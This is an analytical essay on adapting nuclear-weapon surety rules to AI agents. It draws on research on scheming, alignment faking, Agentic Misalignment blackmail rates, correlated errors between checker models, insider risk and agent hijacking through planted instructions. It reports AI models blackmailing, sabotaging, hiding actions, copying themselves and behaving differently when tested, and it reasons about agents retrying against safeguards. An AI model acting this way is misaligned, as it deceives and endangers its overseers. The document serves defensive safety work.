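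Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that people who deny machine intentions underrate how far the law already departs from real mental states. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm because the seller's words and conduct had seemed serious, though he claimed he had agreed as a joke. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh an AI system's autonomy, persistence toward a goal and opacity, along with the trust its designers meant it to invite and the setting. In high-risk settings, they would accept a lower threshold for calling an act intentional. The same act might then count as intentional in a damages suit but not in a criminal trial.

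The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Both keep responsibility with people, and both let courts attribute an intention to a system without claiming that it actually has one. For surety, the useful point in *The Phantom Agent* is that an institution may define "intentional" to suit its own purpose, as Sandia's engineers did in 1961 when they counted psychotic acts as deliberate.

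### Whether the system knew

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates deliberate harm from accidents by whether the AI knows it will cause harm, rather than whether it wants to. The paper sorts severe risks from future, very capable AI by the remedies that work against them, much as Sandia sorted weapon hazards. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system directly causes harm without knowing it will, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing any single one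 would not have helped.

Under this scheme, the misread order is a mistake. The software fault is also closest to a mistake, although the model did nothing. The hidden aim is misalignment, because the agent acted despite the officer's refusal. Here, focusing on knowledge suits surety better than focusing on reasons, because a known side effect is enough to make an act deliberate.

The shortcut is harder to classify because the answer depends on how broadly one reads the word "know". Shah and colleagues read it very broadly. They include "instinctive" biases acquired in training, cases where training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful act is good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. On that reading, the forged initials are misalignment. In everyday English, though, a habit is not knowledge, and many readers would call the same event a mistake.

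The planted instruction fits the definition of misuse poorly, because the user is the battalion, not the attacker. The paper also describes misuse more loosely, as any human deliberately using the system to cause harm, and that wording fits better. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps.

An army would also need to change whose wishes count in the test. Suppose the developer, a contractor, trains the agent to send urgent requests without waiting, and the officer forbids this. An agent that sends one anyway follows the developer's intent but breaks the order. For surety, the test has to refer to proper command authority.

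The classification matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues propose handling mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, and they expect mistakes to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They add a second line of defense against misalignment, which treats the AI as an untrusted insider by monitoring it and limiting its access. They would address misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous capabilities.

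These remedies can work against each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse it catastrophically. They discuss future general AI, but the battalion may face a similar tension. Training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully should make a hidden aim less likely, but it might also make the agent more likely to follow an instruction that an enemy planted.

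### Accident, misuse and structure

The simplest way to divide AI risk is into accidents and misuse, which *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described as the prevailing approach at the time. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Because "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people who built or run the system, the software fault, the misread order, the shortcut and the hidden aim are all accidents, and only the planted instruction is misuse. Surety requires separating an agent's inadvertent acts from its deliberate ones, but the accident group contains both.

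| Cause | Did the agent intend to send the request? | Did the agent act knowing that the request was unwanted? | Accident or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | No | No | Accident |
| Misread order | Yes | No | Accident |
| Learned shortcut | Yes | Only if a trained habit counts as knowing | Accident |
| Hidden aim | Yes | Yes | Accident |
| Planted instruction | Yes | Probably not | Misuse |

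No two of these questions divide the causes in the same way.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the two categories also missed a kind of cause they called structure, meaning the incentives and competition around a technology. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project at the time. Similarly, a battalion under pressure to shoot faster than its enemy might give an agent permission to transmit, which would make each of the five causes more dangerous.

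AI researcher David Krueger wants to drop the distinction between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) discusses the risk of human extinction from AI, which he thinks is mostly structural. He argues that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unforeseeable and so excuses the developers who took it, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster. He expects something in between, in which people who do not want a disaster accept some risk of one for a large personal gain.

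Several readers objected in the comments. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and that a presidential commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as another example. Byrnes also defended a narrower distinction between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger answered that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications".

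The objectors have the stronger argument about the word, at least for nuclear weapons, where the first standard forbids a nuclear yield in an accident no matter how careless anyone was. Krueger's remark about intentions is harder to answer. The battalion's designers wanted requests to be both fast and approved, but they never spelled out what the agent should do when an officer is slow, and the agent filled that gap with the shortcut. Whether it went against their intention depends on what they would have said if asked.

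### Evidence that could reveal intent

Even with an agreed definition, investigators would need evidence. An agent can leave more evidence than a person does, because its operators can log every input, output and tool request. The most useful evidence seems to be what the agent wrote about its reasons, whether it kept going past obstacles, whether it hid anything, and whether it behaves differently when tested.

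Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators would start with that text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often it omits something that changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

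The second experiment is closer to the case of the forged initials. A model was trained on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to exploit the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of six training setups it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Reasoning that mentions no learned shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one. An incriminating passage is stronger evidence, because the task doesn't require the model to write one, but it still doesn't prove what caused the act.

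Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged the work along the way with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. They ran fifty trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the failures. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It changed its approach, sometimes switching programming languages, and never replaced the assigned goal with a different one. In some trials it gave up and named the obstacle that had stopped it. Courts treat such persistence in people as a sign of purpose.

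A result of zero in fifty is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The larger problem is that persistence helps distinguish the software fault from a misread order, a planted instruction or a hidden aim, but does not help distinguish those three from each other. An agent acting on any of the three would look for another channel if the radio failed.

Concealment is stronger evidence that an act was deliberate, because an agent that has misread an order has nothing to hide. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information, in more than 180 environments. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 percent of cases. After the model was trained to reason about written rules against such conduct, the rate fell to 0.4 percent. The researchers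 built the environments to provoke the behavior, so neither figure predicts how often it would occur in ordinary use. An agent can also conceal something without meaning to. The forged initials hide the missing approval from the battery, but the agent may have written them only out of a habit, learned in training, of filling empty boxes.

If an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, that affects how far the other evidence about it can be trusted. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The researchers asked the model to consider in its reasoning whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent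 of those where it concluded it was a test.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers sorted the runs by the model's written reasoning, which is unreliable. Schoen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by altering the reasoning itself. Covert actions became less common when the altered reasoning showed awareness of a test and more common when it did not. A good record in testing may therefore overstate how well an agent will behave in real use. The change does not prove bad intent, though, because a conscientious soldier also behaves differently in an exercise.

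### Why certification can't rest on intent

Suppose a certifier proposed to approve the battalion's agent on the finding that it would never deliberately send an unauthorized request. The case against this has three premises:

- Intent is ill-defined for AI agents.
- Where somebody has defined it, it is hard to observe.
- Certification comes before the act, when there is no intent to examine.

The premise about definition draws on the disagreements above. The best reply is that hard cases do not make the easy ones unclear, so vagueness alone would not prevent certification. The software fault is inadvertent on every account that looks at the agent's own choices, and the hidden aim is deliberate on any account that treats known side effects as deliberate. Human intention has borderline cases too, and the nuclear program has dealt with them for decades. An agency could rule that any act against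 a refusal in the agent's input is deliberate, and could also settle the case of the learned shortcut by rule.

The premise about observation is stronger, although an agent is in some ways easier to study than a person. A tester can copy an agent, run it thousands of times and change one detail at a time. The behavioral test of intention requires such trials, and nobody can run them on a suspected traitor. An agent's written reasoning may also reveal more when the stakes are high. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their purpose when a task was too hard to do without writing the reasoning down.

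This works reasonably well for the shortcut, which varied tests could expose just as moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent. It works badly for a rare hidden aim. To be 95 percent confident that an agent misbehaves less than once in a million requests, a tester needs about three million runs without misbehavior that the agent can't tell from real use. Otherwise, the runs may show only how it behaves in tests.

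The military's personnel reliability program already certifies people before they act, based on what they are likely to do. A certifier could judge an agent's tendencies in the same way. But an agent's conduct depends heavily on what it reads, and it reads the enemy's document after certification, so an agent with a clean record and no aim of its own would still send the request.

The military requires a second person near a weapon rather than relying on character alone, even for people. The battalion could similarly require a code that only the duty officer holds and that the battery's equipment checks before accepting a request. This check would have blocked the request for the farmhouse in all five cases, unless the agent tricked the officer into entering the code. A certifier could test the check without deciding what the agent intended.

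## One agent as weapon, operator and insider

The duty officer's code would stop an unapproved request for fire because the officer, not the agent sending the request, holds the code. Nuclear surety relies on many such separations. The Department of Defense sets design limits for equipment, screens the people who work with weapons, and keeps knowledge of a weapon's weak points from people with access to weapons.

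Suppose a weapons depot gives one AI agent three jobs. The agent runs the tester that checks each replacement cable before technicians install it. It reviews the finished work record and adds the second signature. At night it reads the depot's account logs and reports signs of misuse. On paper, the depot has test equipment, a second operator and insider monitoring, but all three depend on the same model, so a flaw in that model can affect all three jobs.

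The Department of Defense wants people to judge its layers of safeguards as a whole. An inspector who certified the depot's tester, signatures and log reviews separately would miss their common point of failure.

The depot is hypothetical, but more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) noted that nuclear operations had used rule-based programs for decades. They judged machine learning too immature to run such high-risk tasks without human control, and expected cautious governments to adopt it slowly for nuclear operations. The US military has since put AI models on classified networks, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the model-testing group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. More than 1.3 million people have used the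 military's GenAI.mil service, where staff can build agents that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The memorandum does not describe any use of AI in nuclear weapon operations.

### What design safety still covers

Engineers can certify a part from its failure rate because the rate stays roughly constant until the part ages or somebody changes it. An agent's conduct depends on the text it reads, so it can shift even when the agent itself hasn't changed. The depot's agent could handle ten thousand work orders correctly and then misread the next one because a new supplier words its labels differently. An error rate that a certifier measures on a sample of work orders holds only for work orders that resemble the sample.

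The agent is also likely to repeat its mistakes across its jobs. If it misunderstands a label when it tests the cable, it will probably misunderstand the same label when it reviews the record.

Safeguards inside the weapon still work, because they don't depend on who or what runs the equipment outside. For example, the Department of Defense requires that the nuclear design itself, without a separate safing device, prevent a significant yield if the explosive goes off at one point. An agent can't change this with a false record or a command. Coded locks also still work, provided that the agent neither holds the code nor controls the equipment that enters it. For some weapon systems, the military removes critical components and stores them securely elsewhere until an order authorizing use arrives. An agent could falsify the record of a component's location, but someone would still have to carry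 the component to the weapon.

An uncrewed vehicle lacks one of these outside barriers. Horowitz and colleagues warned that uncrewed nuclear platforms "could be hacked or slip out of control". A bomber's crew is a safeguard separate from the bomber because it can notice that something is wrong and refuse to go on. If software flies the aircraft alone, the operator is part of the equipment and can't serve as a separate safeguard.

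### Screening an operator that has copies

The personnel reliability program covers people who control, handle or have access to nuclear weapons, and people who control someone else's access. It also covers anyone with access to sealed authenticators, which crews use to check that an order is genuine. The Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation of these people, not just a check before they start.

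Continuous evaluation suits people because their problems usually develop gradually and show in daily life. A supervisor notices that a sergeant has started drinking or stopped sleeping. An agent has no daily life to observe, and its conduct may change within an afternoon because a developer installs a new version, an administrator gives it a new tool or someone rewrites its instructions.

A clean record is also weaker evidence for an AI agent than for a human. A sergeant's ten years of good service are evidence about that one person, but an agent's record, perhaps earned on easy work at one depot, is applied to every copy the military installs elsewhere, including places where the work is harder. Suspending an agent is also more disruptive. When a supervisor takes a sergeant off duty, someone else covers the shift, but a serious flaw in a model is a reason to suspend every copy at once,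 and a commander who depends on the model for forty jobs will be reluctant to do that.

One advantage of copies is that a flaw found in any of them is a warning about all of them. Screening can therefore still work as repeated testing of the model, with a new round after each change to the version, tools or instructions. Pistillo and colleagues similarly recommend that the government check a model's reliability throughout its use as well as at purchase, and write down in advance which behavior would disqualify it.

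### The second person

The two-person rule adds a check that does not depend on either person's record. The Department of Defense requires each person to be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures", which covers both mistakes and misconduct. The rule therefore works to the extent that the two people make different mistakes and would not both misbehave on the same occasion.

The rule calls for two authorized "persons", so software can't fill either place unless the safety rules for a particular weapon system allow an exception. Software could still weaken the rule if both technicians ask the same model whether a step is correct. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this kind of dependence on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the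 crowd's forecasts moved toward the AI models' predictions. Once Spiro allowed for forecasters moving closer to the truth, the models had no detectable influence. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so a tired technician with a checklist may defer to a model more than they do.

Putting a model in the second seat would be a larger step. The cheapest way is to run another copy of the model in the first. Two copies can give different answers, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, but they make many of the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four small models on questions that had two possible answers. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.68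 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both agents err on exactly the same questions.

Begin and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among *N* agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies are worth an estimated 1.4 independent forecasters, and in the tests forty copies were worth hardly more than five copies. For two checkers, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.2 independent checkers if both are copies of the same model and about 1.4 if they are different models.

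For a two-person team, the more useful number is how often both miss the same bad step. If each misses a share *p* of bad steps, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Two independent checkers who each miss 1 bad step in 100 will both miss 1 in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.40, they both miss about 1 in 250. At 0.68, they both miss about 1 in 150, so the second checker adds little. These estimates use correlations from a very different setting. The main model in the study got about 30 percent of its questions wrong, and the questions target popular misconceptions, which probably makes models err together more. Begin and colleagues did not test rare errors.

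They found part of the cause. Developers usually finish a model by training it toward answers that people prefer, and in one family of models this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. In another test, giving copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. A depot that told its second copy to be suspicious would benefit, though less than it would from a separate mind.

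### A different model in the second seat

A model from another company seems a better candidate, but how much better is hard to judge from the company name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

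In the study, models also graded each other, which is close to what the second seat does. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. Graders scored weaker models too high, and often inflated scores most for models from their own company.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and found an average error correlation of 0.77. He compares this with earlier research that put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. But some of the 0.77 comes from how he measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 80 points, though neither has made a mistake.

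*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that estimates of excess agreement can "virtually disappear" when an analyst chooses a different baseline. An analyst who assumes that some questions are harder than others will expect many models to miss the same ones, and so will see less agreement to explain.

For surety, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause. If both seats miss a step because it is hard, the step still goes ahead. The objection does matter when comparing with people, who also tend to find the same things hard. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which decided from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Different students' versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

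*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Agents built on 23 models wrote 48 programs that passed an entrance test, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

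Ron and colleagues then had programs vote in groups of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how far programs written by twelve models for 224 problems fell short of failing independently. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of that possible improvement. Changing the programming language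 or the wording of the request helped much less than changing the model.

A second copy of a model should not count as a second person. A different model is worth having as an extra check because it would catch some errors that a copy would miss, but the evidence does not support counting it as independent. Pairing a person with a model may give more variety, although Spiro found that human forecasters had leaned the same way as the models on most topics even before ChatGPT existed. He studied only five topics, too few to settle the matter. All of this evidence concerns mistakes, which are only the "incorrect" half of the rule.

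### The arithmetic of shared causes

The depot's three jobs are three chances to catch a bad cable: the test, the second signature and the log review, if a bad cable leaves traces there. Assume that each check misses 1 bad cable in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same cable this often:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for causes that several safeguards share. It divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat all the safeguards at once, and the rest strike each safeguard separately. With *q* as the failure rate of one safeguard, the chance that all three fail is roughly:

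P = β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)³

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The second term is less than 1 in a billion, so it hardly matters.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
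| All | 1 in 1,000 |

An overlap of a tenth of failures makes the result 100,000 times worse. Adding a fourth check with the same shared cause would improve it by less than a thousandth of one percent. Money is far better spent on reducing the overlap than on another check by the same model.

Nobody knows β for the depot's agent. Judging by the correlations between models, it could be well above a tenth when one model does every job, but converting a correlation into β requires further assumptions. The β model also simplifies by treating every shared cause as defeating all the safeguards and by giving every safeguard the same fixed failure rate.

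The fixed rate is the assumption that fits an agent worst, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try again. If it makes 1,000 independent tries at one safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

If the agent can work on three such safeguards one at a time and keep each success, it has about a 25 percent chance of getting through all of them with 1,000 tries at each. If all three must fail on the same try, its chance of success in 1,000 tries is about one in a million. This is a good reason to build safeguards that reset after any failed attempt.

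These results assume that every try has the same chance of success, that tries are independent, and that nobody notices. An agent that learns from each failure will do better than 63 percent. But if 999 in 1,000 such safeguards never fail and the other always does, repetition gains nothing, because every try against the same safeguard has the same result. Limiting attempts helps in most cases. A safeguard that locks after five independent tries fails about 0.5 percent of the time, and the lock also alerts a person that something is trying to get through.

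### Knowledge and access in the same agent

An insider already has authorized access. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a San Francisco network engineer who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fiber-optic network and then denied the city control over parts of it. The US government's definition of insider threat includes harm done "unwittingly". This makes the category easier to apply to AI agents than deliberate unauthorized use, because an analyst can call an agent an insider risk without deciding what it intended.

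Nuclear rules limit what any one insider can do by separating knowledge from access. For example, people with access to Sigma 14 secrets can't serve on two-person teams. To enforce this, a senior Department of Defense official notifies the military services when the department's personnel receive Sigma 14 access, and the services keep track of who has it.

That system depends on a named person, who can be in only one place, gaining knowledge at a known time. A model gets its knowledge from training, from documents it can open and from its own reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues mention reports that developers have used military data to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Every copy of a fine-tuned model has whatever it learned from that training. If somebody fine-tuned a model on Sigma 14 material for use in a weapons laboratory, a copy at the depot would have both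 the knowledge and the access.

An agent might also find a weakness that nobody told it about. The National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to search networks for exploitable weaknesses, according to the same memorandum. A clever technician can find weaknesses too, but it takes time, and nobody else learns of them unless the technician passes them on. The categories also become harder to separate. Sigma 15 covers the design of the locks and other features that control a weapon's use, and the public instruction does not bar people with this access from two-person teams. A model that is good at finding flaws may need little more than knowledge of how a lock works to figure out how to get around it.

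The principle still works if the services apply it to models instead of people. All copies of a model, and all agents that read from the same stored memory, would count as one insider. The services would keep a list of models that had been trained on Sigma 14 material or could retrieve it, and would allow none of them on a network that reaches weapons. The list can't cover what a model might deduce for itself, so the services would also have to limit what the agent can do at the depot, whatever it knows.

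### Experiments on models as insiders

The evidence on the "unauthorized" half of the two-person rule comes mainly from *Agentic Misalignment*, the June 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

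The researchers gave the blackmail scenario to models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. VentureBeat reported a low of 65 percent among leading models. In other scenarios, models leaked sensitive defense blueprints. In the most extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most of the models did so when they faced replacement and a conflict with the executive's plans.

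The researchers largely agreed with the obvious objection that their scenarios were contrived. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", that real deployments usually offer other ways out, and that the setup with the emergency alert was "extremely contrived". They added that models would normally refuse harmful requests.

They answered that models from different developers behaved alike, which suggested that the risk was not specific to one company's training methods. They also expected companies to give agents specific goals and access to large amounts of information, and expected such agents to meet obstacles. They said the models' written reasoning showed that the models deliberately chose harm as the best route to a goal, though such reasoning is imperfect evidence. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it took the situation to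 be real than when it suspected a test, so an artificial setting does not necessarily exaggerate the behavior.

The objection is sound about the rates, and nobody should expect anything near 96 percent from an agent in an ordinary office. It is a weaker reason to ignore the experiments, because nuclear analysts routinely work with contrived cases. The study that found a route to an unauthorized launch of the Polaris missile had to imagine a knowledgeable crew member who wanted to launch it. For surety, the situation has to be credible. It is credible enough that an agent handling email would read about its own replacement, but much less credible that it would have only two options.

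Because models from different developers behave similarly, a second developer's model may be a weak check on the first if it fills the second seat. If one model blackmails in 96 percent of runs and another in 80 percent, both would do so at least 76 percent of the time in the same scenario, whatever the relationship between their choices. This applies only if the second model faces the same pressure as the first. The depot could ensure that the checking model has nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, and the experiments provide no evidence that a model in that position would join in.

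Evidence about newer models is less exact. In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues listed behaviors that researchers have seen in tests, including blackmail, sabotage, unapproved reporting to outsiders and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. For sabotage, they cited 2026 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but gave no rates. They also cautioned that a model that misbehaves in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so in real use, although a few odd cases have already occurred outside the laboratory.

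They conclude from this that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That goes too far, because although the damage may look the same, the warning signs differ, and a human traitor does not have copies in other posts. Their point about the gap in the rules is better supported, since most rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel" and so may not cover a model at all.

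To fill the gap, they recommend testing models under conditions close to their actual use, monitoring them continuously and preparing a procedure for withdrawing their access. The depot could adopt all of these measures and still gain little if the agent kept reviewing the logs of its own activity. The depot could instead give that job to a person, or to a simple program that checks each entry against fixed rules.

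## Agents steered by an outsider

A simple program with fixed rules has another advantage over the depot's agent for reading logs, because no log entry can change what it does next. The agent reads the log as text, and outsiders write some of that text. When a login fails, many systems record whatever the person typed as a username. If a stranger typed a sentence meant for an AI agent, the depot's agent will read it that night.

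In a case like this, the outsider uses the agent's access for their own purpose, so they don't need a password or an accomplice at the depot.

### How planted text becomes an instruction

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, calls this agent hijacking. It is a type of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through material that it reads and not through its user. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI traces the weakness to the way developers build agents, which generally combines trusted instructions and outside data into one input. An attack takes four steps:

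1. The outsider puts text where the agent will find it, such as an email, a supplier's document, a web page or a log entry.
2. The agent opens it in the course of ordinary work, and the program around the model copies the text into the model's input, next to the depot's own instructions.
3. The model generates its next step from the whole input. Developers can label the outside text as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders in it, but the model sometimes follows the planted order anyway.
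4. The program carries out that step with the permissions the depot gave the agent.

An outsider can also act before the depot installs the agent. Developers train models on text from many sources, and someone who can add to those sources may be able to make a model behave a certain way only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Tests that never include the phrase won't reveal the behavior.

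A supplier can steer an agent more directly, by planting instructions in something the agent loads. Agents load tools that other people publish, along with "skills", which are files of guidance for particular tasks. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 published components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26 percent contained planted instructions. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks for such code would have found nothing. The percentage covers only flagged skills, so it does not show how common planted instructions are among all skills.

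### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew of a version of this problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company let the compiler write to files in the compiler's own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

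The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and "no way to keep them apart". Hardy argued that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. The billing records were lost, and Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

His remedy was a capability, a kind of key that identifies one file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a key to the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own key for the statistics. A customer without a key to the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

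The depot's agent also acts with the depot's authority while taking direction from others, and anyone who can give it text to read may be able to direct it.

### Whose act the rules would judge

Suppose an outsider plants a line of text that leads an agent on a weapon-support network to send a command through its own valid account, and that command is one step toward arming a weapon. The agent sends it because it processes the line as an order. The operators did not intend the command to be sent. Only the outsider did, and the outsider may be on another continent and have done nothing except write the line.

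If "inadvertent" means that nobody intended the act, the third standard does not apply. The second standard forbids deliberate arming but does not specify whose intention counts. Neither does the Department of Defense's definition of deliberate unauthorized use, which covers "any intentional" arming that proper command authority has not approved. If only the agent's intention counts, the answer is as uncertain as in the fire-support case, because the agent meant to send the command but probably did not mean to send it without approval.

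Classifying these cases by the outsider's intention is simpler, and Sandia Corporation's 1961 list offers a precedent, since it put crews misled by local intelligence among the deliberate hazards. An enemy who gives a crew false intelligence is doing much the same thing as one who gives an agent a false order.

Neither a planted email nor a remote login counts as "access" under the fourth standard. Its 2024 revision covers digital means, but "access" still refers to physical closeness. The Department of Defense specifies that a person who uses a stand-off weapon from outside the exclusion area, the restricted zone around a nuclear weapon, does not have close physical proximity. A planted email works from even farther away. The agent is not near the weapon either, and a technician who acts on its output has authorized access. An outsider can therefore influence what happens to a weapon without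 anyone gaining unauthorized access to it.

That leaves "unauthorized actions", which the department does not define. Each action here may look permitted on its own. Anyone can send the depot an email, and the agent's account allows it to issue the command. The standard works only if an action counts as unauthorized whenever nobody with authority approved it, even if the account allows it.

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defines an unauthorized act as any action that proper authority has not authorized and approved, whether deliberate or unintended, malevolent or not. The department's safety rules deal with acts that nobody meant to compromise surety, including errors. Its use-control rules, which guard against unauthorized detonation, deal with acts that are "both deliberate and malevolent". A hijacked agent concerns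 both sets of rules, because the agent's part resembles an error and the outsider's part is an attack. Coverage by both is better than coverage by neither, provided that the people responsible for each part share information.

The Department of Energy also guards against denial of authorized use, meaning any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working as intended. One of its examples is creating the perception that a critical component is faulty. Planted text that makes an agent report good parts as faulty would qualify, although the fourth standard would cover it only if it could also lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorized use. The order applies to the Department of Energy and its contractors, not the military.

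Both departments have supply-chain rules that apply to the earlier routes. The Department of Energy requires protection against components whose malicious content could override use control, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses threats from suppliers of critical weapons and information systems. A file of written guidance is an unusual component, though, and an inspector checking for altered chips and code may not think to read it.

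### A campaign that outsiders ran through an agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

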